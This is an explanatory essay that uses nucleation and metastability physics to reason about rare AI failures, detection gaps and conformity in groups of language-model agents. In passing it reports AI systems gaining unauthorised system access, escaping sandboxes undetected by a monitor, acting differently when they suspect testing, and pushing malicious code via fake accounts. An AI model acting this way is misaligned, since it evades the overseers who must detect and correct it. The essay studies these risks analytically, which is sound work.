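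We can learn even less about the barrier from the record. If the rate per conversation is A exp(−E/T), E/T is the barrier divided by the strength of the noise. After n quiet conversations, the limit of 3/n on the rate means that E/T is at least ln(An/3). Ten times as many quiet conversations raise that minimum by only 2.3, and we can't calculate it because nobody knows the prefactor A for a language model.

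### Copies that share their weights

In physics, the expected number of critical bubbles is the nucleation rate times volume times time, so watching two litres of water for an hour provides as much evidence as watching one litre for two hours. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) likewise defines the universe's decay rate per unit of four-volume, which is space multiplied by time. It adds that no finite period of observation could absolutely rule out such a decay, but a long enough period without one would be strong evidence against a particular rate.

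The counterpart for an AI system is its exposure, measured in conversations or in copies multiplied by hours. But multiplying is valid only if the copies or conversations can fail independently. Copies of one model have the same weights, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others. If failures come from unlucky sampling, each conversation counts as a separate trial. If they come from particular inputs, repeating a harmless input adds almost no new evidence.

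Suppose the billion conversations consist of a million different situations, each of which occurred a thousand times, and that the model always fails in a bad situation and never in a good one. The record then contains only a million independent tests, so up to three situations in a million could be bad. The next ten billion conversations might contain ten million new situations, of which up to 30 could be bad. Each would recur a thousand times, so the clean record is compatible with up to 30,000 failures, compared with 30 if every conversation were an independent test.

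Some triggers reach every copy at once, such as a change to a website that all the copies consult. A million copies that run through 300 quiet days have only 300 days of exposure to such triggers, so the daily chance of one could still be 1%. Many short conversations are also weak evidence about one long run if the hazard changes during a run.

Averages hide this kind of shared risk. For one hypothetical decay rate of the universe, the 2007 cosmology paper calculates a minimum of about seven expected deaths per century in a population of nearly seven billion. The decay would kill everyone or no one, so this figure means a one-in-a-billion chance per century that everyone dies.

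### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test can extract more from a query than whether the model failed on it once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each query's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They converted it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, suggests that at the top of the range the share S of queries scoring above ψ should follow a straight line:

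ln S = aψ + b, with a negative.

The share S of queries that score higher than the riskiest of n queries is about 1/n, so the highest score rises by the same amount each time n grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

The table shows an invented case in which −ln p halves with each tenfold increase.

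| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |

A developer who asked 1,000 of these queries once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The zero-event limit would then allow an average failure rate of up to 0.3%, but it would not show that a much more dangerous query was likely to turn up later. The developer could see the trend by measuring the elicitation probabilities.

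Jones and colleagues first tested requests for dangerous information about ten chemicals and nine biological substances on two Claude models and their base models. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Fitting a log-normal curve to all the scores instead of only the top ten gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

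Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled many full answers to each query and checked them for useful content. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In three quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

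They also gave a model varied instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small sample had made the model favour the bad option. Answers to such questions may also differ from what a model does when it acts freely.

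Unlike the simple limit, the method accounts for the possibility that a few queries may carry most of the risk, much as freezing tends to start at a few specks of dust. But the largest forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, while popular models handle billions a day. Jones and colleagues also assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, which doesn't hold when attackers adapt to a model.

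Measuring very small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a great many samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a technique that searches a model's internal activations for rare outcomes, because text is made of separate tokens and hard to vary gradually. The technique's estimates could supply the probabilities that Jones and colleagues extrapolate.

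### When a record stops counting

All these calculations assume a constant rate. But a nucleation rate depends exponentially on the barrier, so a driving force only 10% stronger can raise the rate a thousandfold. If a model update had an effect that large, a billion quiet conversations with the old version would count for no more than about a million with the new one, and the upper limit on the rate would rise from three per billion to about three per million.

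An operator rarely knows how much an update has changed the barrier, or whether a barrier exists at all. New tools and new users can also change it, even if the weights stay fixed. After any such change, a cautious operator would restart the count of time without incident and treat the old record as background evidence about similar systems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe, widespread and unknown misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. This is reasonable if the models are similar in whatever determines the rate of sudden change. But the report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", in which case the older record would be misleading.

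### Disasters that leave no one to record them

A quiet record is even weaker evidence if the event would have left nobody alive to observe it. Anyone who checks whether a catastrophe has destroyed the Earth will find that none has, however frequent such catastrophes are, so the Earth's survival so far does not by itself show that they are rare.

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence without this bias. One source is the survival of objects whose destruction would not have affected life on Earth, such as other planets and very old stars. This does not help with vacuum decay, because a bubble that destroyed a distant star might reach observers on Earth before they noticed anything. For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before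 a catastrophe could strike. Because the Earth formed fairly late in the history of the universe, they concluded that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that a fundamental error invalidates their conclusions. A planet's late formation is informative only about disasters that would have prevented planets from forming afterwards. Vacuum decay would do this, but many other disasters would not. One of Tegmark and Bostrom's examples was hostile robots that colonise space, which the reply says would be more likely to take over existing planets than to wait for new ones to form.

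Observer selection in this strict sense applies only to events that leave no one to record them. If a customer-service agent starts deceiving users, or a coding agent deletes a database, there will still be logs and people to read them. A quiet record for such a system is therefore ordinary evidence, with the usual limits. A milder bias remains because developers withdraw models that behave badly, so the models still in service have better records, on average, than all the models ever deployed.

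### Slower recovery before a loss of stability

Instead of waiting for a flip, an operator might watch for signs that the present state is becoming less stable. Let x be the distance of the order parameter from its resting value. After a small disturbance, the system returns at a speed kx while noise of strength s keeps pushing it away:

dx = −kx dt + s dW.

The recovery time is 1/k and the variance of x is s²/(2k). As a growing drive brings the system towards its spinodal, the valley that holds it flattens and k approaches zero. The system then shows critical slowing down: it recovers more slowly, it wanders further, and successive readings become more alike.

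In the simplest model of a spinodal, which has one variable, k is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the spinodal, and the barrier is proportional to the cube of k. The table gives the other quantities for three values of k, with constant noise.

| k | Recovery time | Variance compared with the start | Correlation between readings one time unit apart | Distance left to the spinodal | Barrier left |
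|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 100% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0.61 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 1/4 | 4 | 4 | 0.78 | 6% | 1.6% |

Whether the warning comes in time depends on how strong the noise is. If the barrier starts at 40 times the noise, it has fallen to five times the noise when the variance has doubled, and the system will probably flip before the warning becomes clearer. A barrier that starts at 10,000 times the noise is still 156 times the noise when the variance has quadrupled. Critical slowing down is therefore most useful as a warning in systems with little noise and a slowly growing drive.

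A chance escape need not give any such sign. When the drive is constant, k is constant too, and the system recovers as quickly just before the flip as it did a year earlier. *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, an explanatory post about the method of Hennick and Corlouer described below, makes the same point about first-order transitions, where the system can jump between valleys without either one flattening first. An observer might detect the critical bubble once it has formed, but the flip is already under way by then.

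Researchers have long looked for warning signs in the Greenland ice cores, which record abrupt warmings during the last ice age called Dansgaard–Oeschger events. In 2010 Ditlevsen and Johnsen argued that warning signs are very difficult to find before these events and that the ice-core data do not fit typical models of tipping points. *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* (2015) supports them and concludes that the warmings were partly caused by noise and to some extent spontaneous.

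By contrast, Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues (2011), in *Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, found weak warning signs when they analysed the events together, and they think changing outside conditions brought the climate to a tipping point. Even if they are right, a faint signal that appears only across many events would be of little use to the operator of a single AI system that has not yet flipped.

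Rising variance can also be a false alarm. More varied users would make a system's behaviour more variable without making it less stable, since the variance depends on s as well as on k. Recovery time depends only on k in this model, so a better test is to disturb the system deliberately and time its return. A developer could do this by inserting the same misleading message at intervals and counting the steps an agent takes to return to normal behaviour. If the number of steps increases, the state is becoming less stable, but a chance flip is still possible even if it doesn't.

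### Warnings during training

In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer (2026) apply critical slowing down to networks in training. They choose a probe set of test examples and record the network's loss on each one at regular intervals. They then calculate how strongly the losses rise and fall together over a sliding window of these records. A new ability affects many examples at once, so their losses should start to move together before the ability works well enough to lower the average loss.

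The method computes a covariance matrix from the measurements. Each eigenvalue of the matrix is the amount of movement that one shared pattern accounts for. The method uses the variance of these eigenvalues, called the "spectral heat capacity", as its warning signal. The participation ratio is roughly the number of patterns that account for a substantial share of the movement.

Suppose the losses on 100 examples each have a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of ρ. Their covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 + 99ρ and 99 eigenvalues of 1 − ρ. The heat capacity is the variance of all 100 eigenvalues, which is 99ρ². When ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the heat capacity rises from about 1 to 25 and the participation ratio falls from about 50 to 4, even if the average loss stays the same.

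Hennick and Corlouer proved that the heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions, in which the old state gradually loses its stability. The proof does not cover a rare escape over a barrier, where the signal could at best show that the network had begun to move in a new direction. Dong's precursor for induction also detected a part of the new structure that had already formed. The method takes little compute, since it only requires running the network on the probe set, but it cannot detect an ability that the probe examples do not involve.

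*Feature Lottery?* (2026) tested a different signal, calculated from an image network's internal representations. The network trained normally for two epochs, then for ten more with one of several disturbances. When the disturbance caused a gradual decline, the signal departed from its normal course about eight epochs before accuracy did. When it caused a collapse, the signal changed within a single batch. These lead times come from one run per condition, with thresholds chosen after the results were known. In another run, the signal departed early and accuracy then improved, so the signal can show that a network is changing without showing whether the change is harmful.

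### Events that the record misses

A flip that nobody notices leaves the record looking quiet. If the operator detects only a share d of flips, the zero-event limit becomes 3/(dn). If the operator detects one flip in ten, the 30 possible flips in the earlier example become 300.

Missed incidents have already made one developer less confident. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and no others as severe.

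The wider search found all four known cases, but Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search, so they were not a random sample of all such cases. If they had been, finding all four would imply, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 47%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after these disclosures.

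Detection may also become harder as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some weakened faster than they expected.

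In one experiment, the institute asked models to break out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in the weakest sandbox Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, but 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm. Undetected escapes therefore occurred in about 16% of all runs. For earlier models, fewer than 15% of attempts had succeeded undetected. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the figures do not give the rate in ordinary use.

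Unlike water, a model can also recognise that someone is testing it and behave differently. 凤凰网科技 reports that in another of the institute's tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. If a model always behaved well when it considered this, only the other 4% of runs would be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. In that case, 1,000 clean test runs would count as only 40, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to 7.5%. This is a pessimistic reading, because a model may consider the possibility, dismiss it and act as usual.

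It is uncertain how much the suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It adds that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much those choices would have differed without that awareness, or in which direction. According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026), Anthropic and the institute both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test.

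In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were similarly guarded. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not measure how much misaligned behaviour those methods miss. Without an estimate of how much is missed, even a very large number of quiet transcripts does not give a reliable upper limit on the rate of such behaviour.

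## Groups of agents held in place by conformity

A group of agents can hold a lasting state even if no member stores it. If each agent tends to side with the majority it sees, a majority can persist even though every member would lean the other way in an evenly divided group. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues measured this effect in language models in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026). Their results are the closest measured match between AI agents and a metastable state in physics.

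A typical experiment had 50 agents, all running on the same model. Each agent held one of two opinions, such as "globalism" or "nationalism". At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with their current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The answer became that agent's entry in the list. Agents kept no memory of earlier steps and did not see their own previous opinion. The prompt gave no arguments for either side and no reward for agreeing. The experiments covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political, with a few everyday ones such as cats and dogs.

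The order parameter is the collective opinion m, the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by the total. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees.

Groups of agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B always moved to "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly divided. When 70% of the agents started with the second opinion, some runs ended with everyone holding the first and others with everyone holding the second. When 90% did, nearly every run ended with everyone holding the second. In contrast, Gemma groups always moved to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", and Llama 3.1 8B groups always moved to "gender self-identification", regardless of the starting split.

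### The rule each agent follows

De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose the first opinion for each value of m. For almost every model and pair, the results fitted one curve:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh β(m + h)].

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity. When β = 0, the agent chooses at random, and when β is large, even a slight majority decides its answer. The number h measures the model's own leaning. An agent is equally likely to choose either opinion when m = −h, so h is the size of the opposing majority that exactly cancels the leaning.

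The same rule describes the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which every atom points up or down and responds to the average of all the others. In that model, β is one over the temperature and the drive h is an outside magnetic field.

For the agents, however, β depends little on the sampling temperature. If the agents' answers varied because tokens are sampled randomly, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 should cut β to a fifth, because it divides the log-odds between the two answers by five. De Marzo and colleagues tried this with two models, and the curves barely changed. The variation presumably comes from the prompts, since the software gave the agents new random names and shuffled the list before every query. A deployed group with fixed names and a fixed order might therefore be more or less noisy, even with the same model.

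### Where the second resting state disappears

The rule for one agent determines where a whole group can settle. Count the first opinion as +1 and the second as −1. An agent that has just answered then has an average opinion of P(m) − [1 − P(m)], which equals tanh β(m + h). The group stops drifting when this matches the average it already has:

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

This equation has one solution for m if β is below 1, and three if β is above 1 and the leaning is weak. The outer two are resting states, and the middle one is a tipping point from which the group moves towards one or the other. If h is positive, the model leans towards the first opinion, and the metastable state is the resting state with negative m, where most agents hold the second opinion.

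As the leaning grows stronger, the tipping point moves towards the metastable state until the two merge and vanish. This is the spinodal. At that point the curve tanh β(m + h) just touches the straight line m, so its slope there is 1. The slope is β(1 − tanh²), and tanh equals m at a solution, which gives

β(1 − m²) = 1, and so m = −√(1 − 1/β).

Putting this value back into the equation and solving for h gives the strongest leaning at which a metastable state can exist:

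h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit h_c is 0.047 for β = 1.2, 0.138 for β = 1.5 and 0.266 for β = 2. More conformist agents can therefore stay trapped against a stronger leaning of their own.

By this criterion, more than 60% of the opinion pairs had a metastable state for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT (here the small model GPT-5 mini). To check the prediction, De Marzo and colleagues ran 20 random pairs ten times each for each of the nine models, starting with about 95% of the agents holding the opinion the model disfavored. The agents tended to keep that opinion when the pair was within the limit, and returned to the one the model favored when it was beyond the limit.

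The agreement is good, but the test is weaker than it may seem because the agents have no memory. P(m) therefore already describes everything they do, apart from any effect of the names and their order in the list, and a group run is little more than repeated draws from the measured curve. The test confirms that the fitted curve is accurate enough and that 50 agents are enough for the theory to apply, but it could not have revealed a separate law of group behaviour.

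The percentages also depend on the prompt's wording. De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions of its opening, for example describing the exercise as a survey or a discussion. The curve was S-shaped with all five, but β and h changed enough that a pair could have a metastable state under one wording and not under another.

### Hysteresis in a group

To test for hysteresis, De Marzo and colleagues added agents with fixed opinions, then slowly varied how many there were and which side they took. These agents act as a drive because they change the majority that the others see. A group with two resting states kept its opinion until the drive reached a threshold, then switched abruptly. When the researchers reversed the drive, the group switched back at a different threshold.

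After the fixed-opinion agents left, a group with a metastable state kept the opinion they had pushed it into, while a group without one returned to its leaning.

Including the fixed-opinion agents in the equation for m gives a predicted threshold for each pair. The observed thresholds clustered around the predictions across all the models, with some scatter. Chance flips make a group switch before the threshold, and too little time to respond makes it switch after, so these two errors could partly cancel. De Marzo and colleagues allowed 50 steps after each change in the drive. If a step means one query to one agent, as it does elsewhere in their paper, the average agent answered only once before they began measuring. Some of the gap between the two thresholds may therefore be due to delay. The runs in which the fixed-opinion agents left are better evidence of a second resting state, because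 nothing was still pushing the group.

The flip changes only the list of current opinions, not the model's weights or any agent's memory. Whoever controls the list can therefore undo the flip by resetting the group to an even split. Someone without that control would have to push the group back past the opposite threshold.

### How long a trapped group lasts

De Marzo and colleagues write that trapped states can persist indefinitely, but this is strictly true only of an infinitely large group. In a finite group, enough agents will eventually happen to choose the favoured opinion at about the same time for the group to escape. The paper doesn't give the lifetime of a trapped state, but one can calculate it from the fitted rule.

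The calculation is possible because this system has a well-defined barrier, unlike a network in training. Only one agent changes at a time, so m moves up and down a single line and cannot circulate. Detailed balance then holds automatically, and there is an energy. Per agent, and in units of the noise, it is

F(m) = −½βm² − βhm + ½(1 + m) ln[½(1 + m)] + ½(1 − m) ln[½(1 − m)].

The first term favours agreement and the second favours the model's leaning. The last two terms account for the number of ways to arrange the opinions, which is far larger for an even split than for a unanimous group.

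Den Hollander and Jovanovski (2019), in *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph*, state the theorem for magnets of this kind. If ΔF is the rise in F from the metastable state to the tipping point, the average time to escape from a group of N grows as

exp(N ΔF).

The 2021 paper *Metastability for Glauber dynamics on the complete graph with coupling disorder* adds that the waiting times become memoryless as the group grows, which nucleation theory requires.

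For example, when β = 1.5 and h = 0.05, the equation for m has solutions at about −0.82, −0.15 and 0.89. In the trapped state, about 91% of the agents hold the opinion the model is biased against, and each agent has a 9% chance of choosing the other each time it answers. The group tips once that share falls to about 58%. F is −0.745 in the trapped state and −0.687 at the tipping point, so the barrier is about 0.058 per agent.

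| Agents | Extra agents that must change sides | exp(N ΔF) | Average wait if each agent answers once a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 18 | 6 hours |
| 200 | 67 | 10⁵ | 4 years |
| 500 | 167 | 4 × 10¹² | 150 million years |

These lifetimes are calculated, and De Marzo and colleagues did not measure them. They include a prefactor of about 20 answers per agent, which follows from the same rule. The first row is rough because the formula assumes a high barrier, and with 50 agents the total barrier is only about three times the noise. Still, it shows that some trapped groups of the size used in the experiments should escape within a few hundred answers per agent.

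The exponential law can be tested on smaller groups, which escape much sooner. With 100 agents, the same example gives an average wait of about 7,000 answers per agent, or 700,000 queries to the model. An experimenter could time many escapes at several group sizes and check whether the logarithm of the average wait rises linearly with N. Group size would play the role that temperature played in the Trento superfluid, because the random choices of individual agents average out better in a larger group. Replacing the agents with the fitted curve would take less computation, but it would test only the mathematics.

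### Does conformity weaken as groups grow?

The table assumes that conformity β and the leaning h stay the same at every group size. De Marzo and colleagues tested this on three models and three opinion pairs in groups of 20 to 500. Conformity stayed level or rose slightly, while the leaning tended to shrink. Both changes would make the trapped state last longer. If h fell from 0.05 to 0.025 by the time the group reached 500, the barrier would rise to about 0.085 per agent and the exponential factor to about 10¹⁸.

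*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) had earlier found the opposite. It used a similar list of opinions with meaningless labels, so the models had almost no leaning. For most of the models tested, β fell once groups became large enough. Even a modest fall in β can remove the metastable state. At β = 1.2, the limit h_c is 0.047, so a group with a leaning of 0.05 would no longer be trapped, however many agents it had.

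The 2024 study also estimated a critical group size for each model, beyond which the agents would practically never all agree. That size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement on six models and found both patterns. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even weak majorities at every group size, and DeepSeek's β stayed near 1.9. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, β declined as groups grew. Itkin estimated GPT-4o's critical size at about 900, more than ten times the earlier estimate. The critical sizes are uncertain because the two studies define the limit differently and Itkin acknowledges that the method overestimates β in small groups.

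Itkin attributes the decline to difficulty identifying a weak majority in a long list. When the prompt also stated how many agents held each opinion, GPT-4o's β no longer fell. In another test, Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, and its accuracy did not decline with the length of the list. Itkin counts this result as support for the explanation, but it fits at least as well with the idea that the model can identify the majority and makes less use of it when choosing its own opinion. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia likewise saw no major differences in simple counting tasks.

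Whatever the cause, the decline appears mainly in older models. In newer ones, the lifetime could plausibly grow exponentially with group size, at least up to the 500 agents that De Marzo and colleagues tested.

### Disturbances that reach every agent

Size protects a group only against noise that affects its members independently. If 500 agents each make an unlucky choice now and then, those choices mostly cancel out, but the effects of a new instruction or a model update don't, because it reaches all the agents at once.

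In the example with β = 1.5, raising the leaning from 0.05 to 0.14 would remove the metastable state. The group would then move to the favoured opinion within a limited number of answers per agent, whether it had 50 members or 50,000. The prompt tests suggest that such changes are realistic, since new wording alone could move a pair across the spinodal. Itkin makes the related point that, in simulated societies generally, fluctuations in the group's average shrink more slowly with size when all agents respond to the same fluctuating signal than when each varies independently.

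The 150 million years in the table is therefore the expected wait for only one kind of flip. A shared disturbance could end the state much sooner, depending on how often the prompt, the model or the surroundings change.

### Why there is no bubble

Large groups hold their state for a long time because every agent sees the whole list. Dissenters therefore cannot shelter one another from the majority the way molecules inside an ice crystal shelter one another from the surrounding water. If ten agents out of 500 dissent, each still sees a large majority against it, so no critical bubble can form and the group has to cross the barrier as a whole.

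Den Hollander and Jovanovski proved that the escape time still grows exponentially with group size when each pair is connected only with a fixed probability. Because the connections are random, there are still no neighbourhoods in which a minority could dominate.

With local contact, size has the opposite effect. In *Metastable lifetimes in a kinetic Ising model*, Rikvold, Tomita and colleagues simulated magnets on square grids of up to 720 by 720 sites, where each site responds only to its four nearest neighbours. The critical droplet is the same size on any size of grid, so the barrier is fixed and the average lifetime is inversely proportional to the grid's area.

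In the fully connected example, going from 50 to 500 agents would make the wait about 200 billion times longer. On a grid, ten times as many sites would cut the wait to a tenth, as long as a single droplet takes over before another forms. Rikvold and colleagues found that once the grid is large enough for many droplets to form and grow together, the wait no longer depends on size. It also becomes predictable, whereas with a single droplet the spread in waiting times is about as large as the average.

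The two cases differ most in an infinite system. There, according to *Scaling properties of the relaxation time near the mean-field spinodal* (2009), a metastable state with full contact never decays on its own until the drive reaches the spinodal, while short-range contact always allows local nucleation.

The way an operator connects agents could therefore matter more than their number. A large group whose members all read a single message board is extremely unlikely to flip by chance, but also extremely unlikely to recover by chance once it has flipped. If the agents are in small teams that mostly talk to their neighbours, one team could flip sooner, and the change might then spread to the others.

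### Agents with only a few contacts

Language models placed on a grid have not yet shown this kind of nucleation. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, gave each agent the yes-or-no states of its four neighbours and asked which state it would like to have. In all three small models tested, the agents' own preference for one answer was much stronger than their neighbours' influence. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, the preference had a strength of about 2.8, and each neighbour's influence had a strength of about 0.35. Four neighbours in agreement would therefore exert a combined influence of about 1.4, half of what is needed to cancel the preference. As De Nobili raised the sampling temperature, agreement faded gradually, without a true phase transition.

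The words used as labels may explain much of this. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had found that models strongly prefer "yes" to "no", so they used arbitrary letters instead. De Nobili also ran each experiment with the labels swapped, which helps detect the preference but does not remove it from an agent's decisions. A grid of agents choosing between two neutral labels would be a fairer test for critical droplets.

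In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), agents met in random pairs and scored points for choosing the same word. They remembered their last five meetings but never saw the whole group. In small groups, early luck often decided which word the group chose. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

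Flint and colleagues simulated these large groups using probabilities extracted from the models. Their agents started with empty memories, so the experiment shows how a group enters a state, not how long it takes to leave. But in the accompanying theory, agreement on either word was stable for some combinations of model and words. In those cases, a large group that began by agreeing on the less favoured word should keep using it, much like De Marzo and colleagues' trapped groups.

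In some cases in the study, agents that preferred one word at the start ended up agreeing on the other. The h in De Marzo and colleagues' rule comes from answers given in a group, so it may not match the preference the same model would show when asked alone.

### Which state is the bad one?

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opinion that its members lean against. The standard is the models' own leanings, not what people want. For example, a group of agents that lean towards cats would count as misaligned if it united behind dogs. People also disagree about many of the political pairs, so there is no agreed human answer for the group to depart from.

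The researchers regard the metastable state here as the failure, and a chance flip would return the group to the behaviour its agents lean towards. The usual worry about deployed systems is that the desired behaviour is the metastable one, and the same equations apply to that case. Suppose a model leans towards skipping safety checks, but each agent performs them because it sees that most others do. Careful behaviour is then the metastable state. A large, fully connected group could keep performing the checks for a very long time, until a new instruction or model update weakened conformity or strengthened the leaning.

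Tests of single agents could miss either problem. They might find a harmless leaning in agents whose group is trapped in harmful behaviour, or a harmful leaning that the group has so far suppressed. Measuring β and h in a group, as De Marzo and colleagues did, would reveal more about both problems.

### When agents give reasons

The agents in these experiments choose between two short phrases and effectively see only how many others chose each one. Deployed agents exchange arguments and evidence, and an argument from one well-informed agent may outweigh a large majority.

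In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 32 agents with different backgrounds or expertise. The agents communicated over networks for eight rounds, sending each other a position with one supporting reason. The share of groups whose initial majority weakened or lost its lead reached 11% to 12% for two of the four models. On mathematics problems, incorrect majorities switched to the right answer more often than correct ones switched to the wrong answer, because agents with the right answer had more influence. A rule that depends only on m cannot produce this difference. But El and colleagues still predicted opinions well by extending the magnet model so that the strength of influence depends on the relationship between two agents and on who has the correct answer.

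*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, by Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), is harder to reconcile with trapped states. Their agents also exchanged text over networks and usually reached agreement. The opinion they agreed on depended strongly on the subject and the models' biases, and hardly at all on the group's starting opinions. Under De Marzo and colleagues' rule, a group behaves this way when its leaning is too strong for a second resting state to exist.

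Networks can also preserve disagreement by keeping opposing camps apart. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), agents debated in pairs and moved up or down a seven-point scale. When agents were connected mainly to others who shared their opinion, separate camps could persist because they seldom met. More mixed networks made agreement easier, and the two models tested often behaved differently on the same network. More contact between the camps might be enough to end the division, so they are not trapped behind a barrier in the sense of De Marzo and colleagues.

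De Marzo and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning, or set it to its minimum, in the models that offered it. Repeating the starting-point test with agents that reason and exchange evidence would show whether a 95% majority can still keep a group from switching to the option it leans toward. If it can, the next step would be to measure how long groups take to switch, since even for the simpler groups that time has only been calculated.

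## How a flip spreads

A flip begins with a wait for a critical bubble to form. The bubble then has to convert everything around it, and how long that takes depends on how each converted part affects the next.

A bubble's wall moves because the new state has the lower energy, which makes the inside push outwards harder than the outside pushes in. *Rest frame of bubble nucleation* (2013) describes a bubble that forms by tunnelling in empty space. It starts at rest with radius r₀, and its wall then accelerates at a constant c²/r₀, as measured by someone moving with the wall, where c is the speed of light. After a time t, its radius R satisfies

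R² = r₀² + c²t².

The wall moves at c√(1 − r₀²/R²), which reaches 99.5% of the speed of light when the bubble has grown to ten times its starting radius. Light that leaves the wall as the bubble forms reaches a distant observer only about r₀/c before the wall does. Even if r₀ were a metre, the observer would have about three billionths of a second of warning.

The bubble may be bright. In *The Signals of Doomsday I* (2025), a decay of the Higgs field releases its energy as particles at the bubble wall, which would make the bubble "a very shiny object". This light would give an observer useful warning only if the wall arrived well after it. Over ten billion light years, a wall slower than light by one part in a billion would arrive ten years after its light. But *New physics beyond the standard model of particle physics and parallel universes* estimates a much smaller difference in speed for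 the Higgs field, which would leave far less than a millisecond of warning even at that distance.

### How much has changed after a given time

In ordinary matter, walls move much more slowly and often at a roughly steady speed, while new bubbles keep forming elsewhere. Let J be the nucleation rate and v the speed of the walls. A point is still in the old state at time t if no bubble has formed close enough and early enough to reach it. A bubble that formed at time s has grown to a radius of v(t − s), so the expected number of bubbles that could have reached the point is

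∫₀ᵗ J × (4π/3)v³(t − s)³ ds = πJv³t⁴/3.

If bubbles form independently at random, the chance that there were none is the exponential of minus this number. The converted fraction is therefore

X = 1 − exp(−πJv³t⁴/3).

This is the Kolmogorov–Johnson–Mehl–Avrami formula. For example, suppose one bubble forms per litre per minute and the walls move one centimetre a minute.

| Minutes | Converted |
|---|---|
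| 1 | 0.1% |
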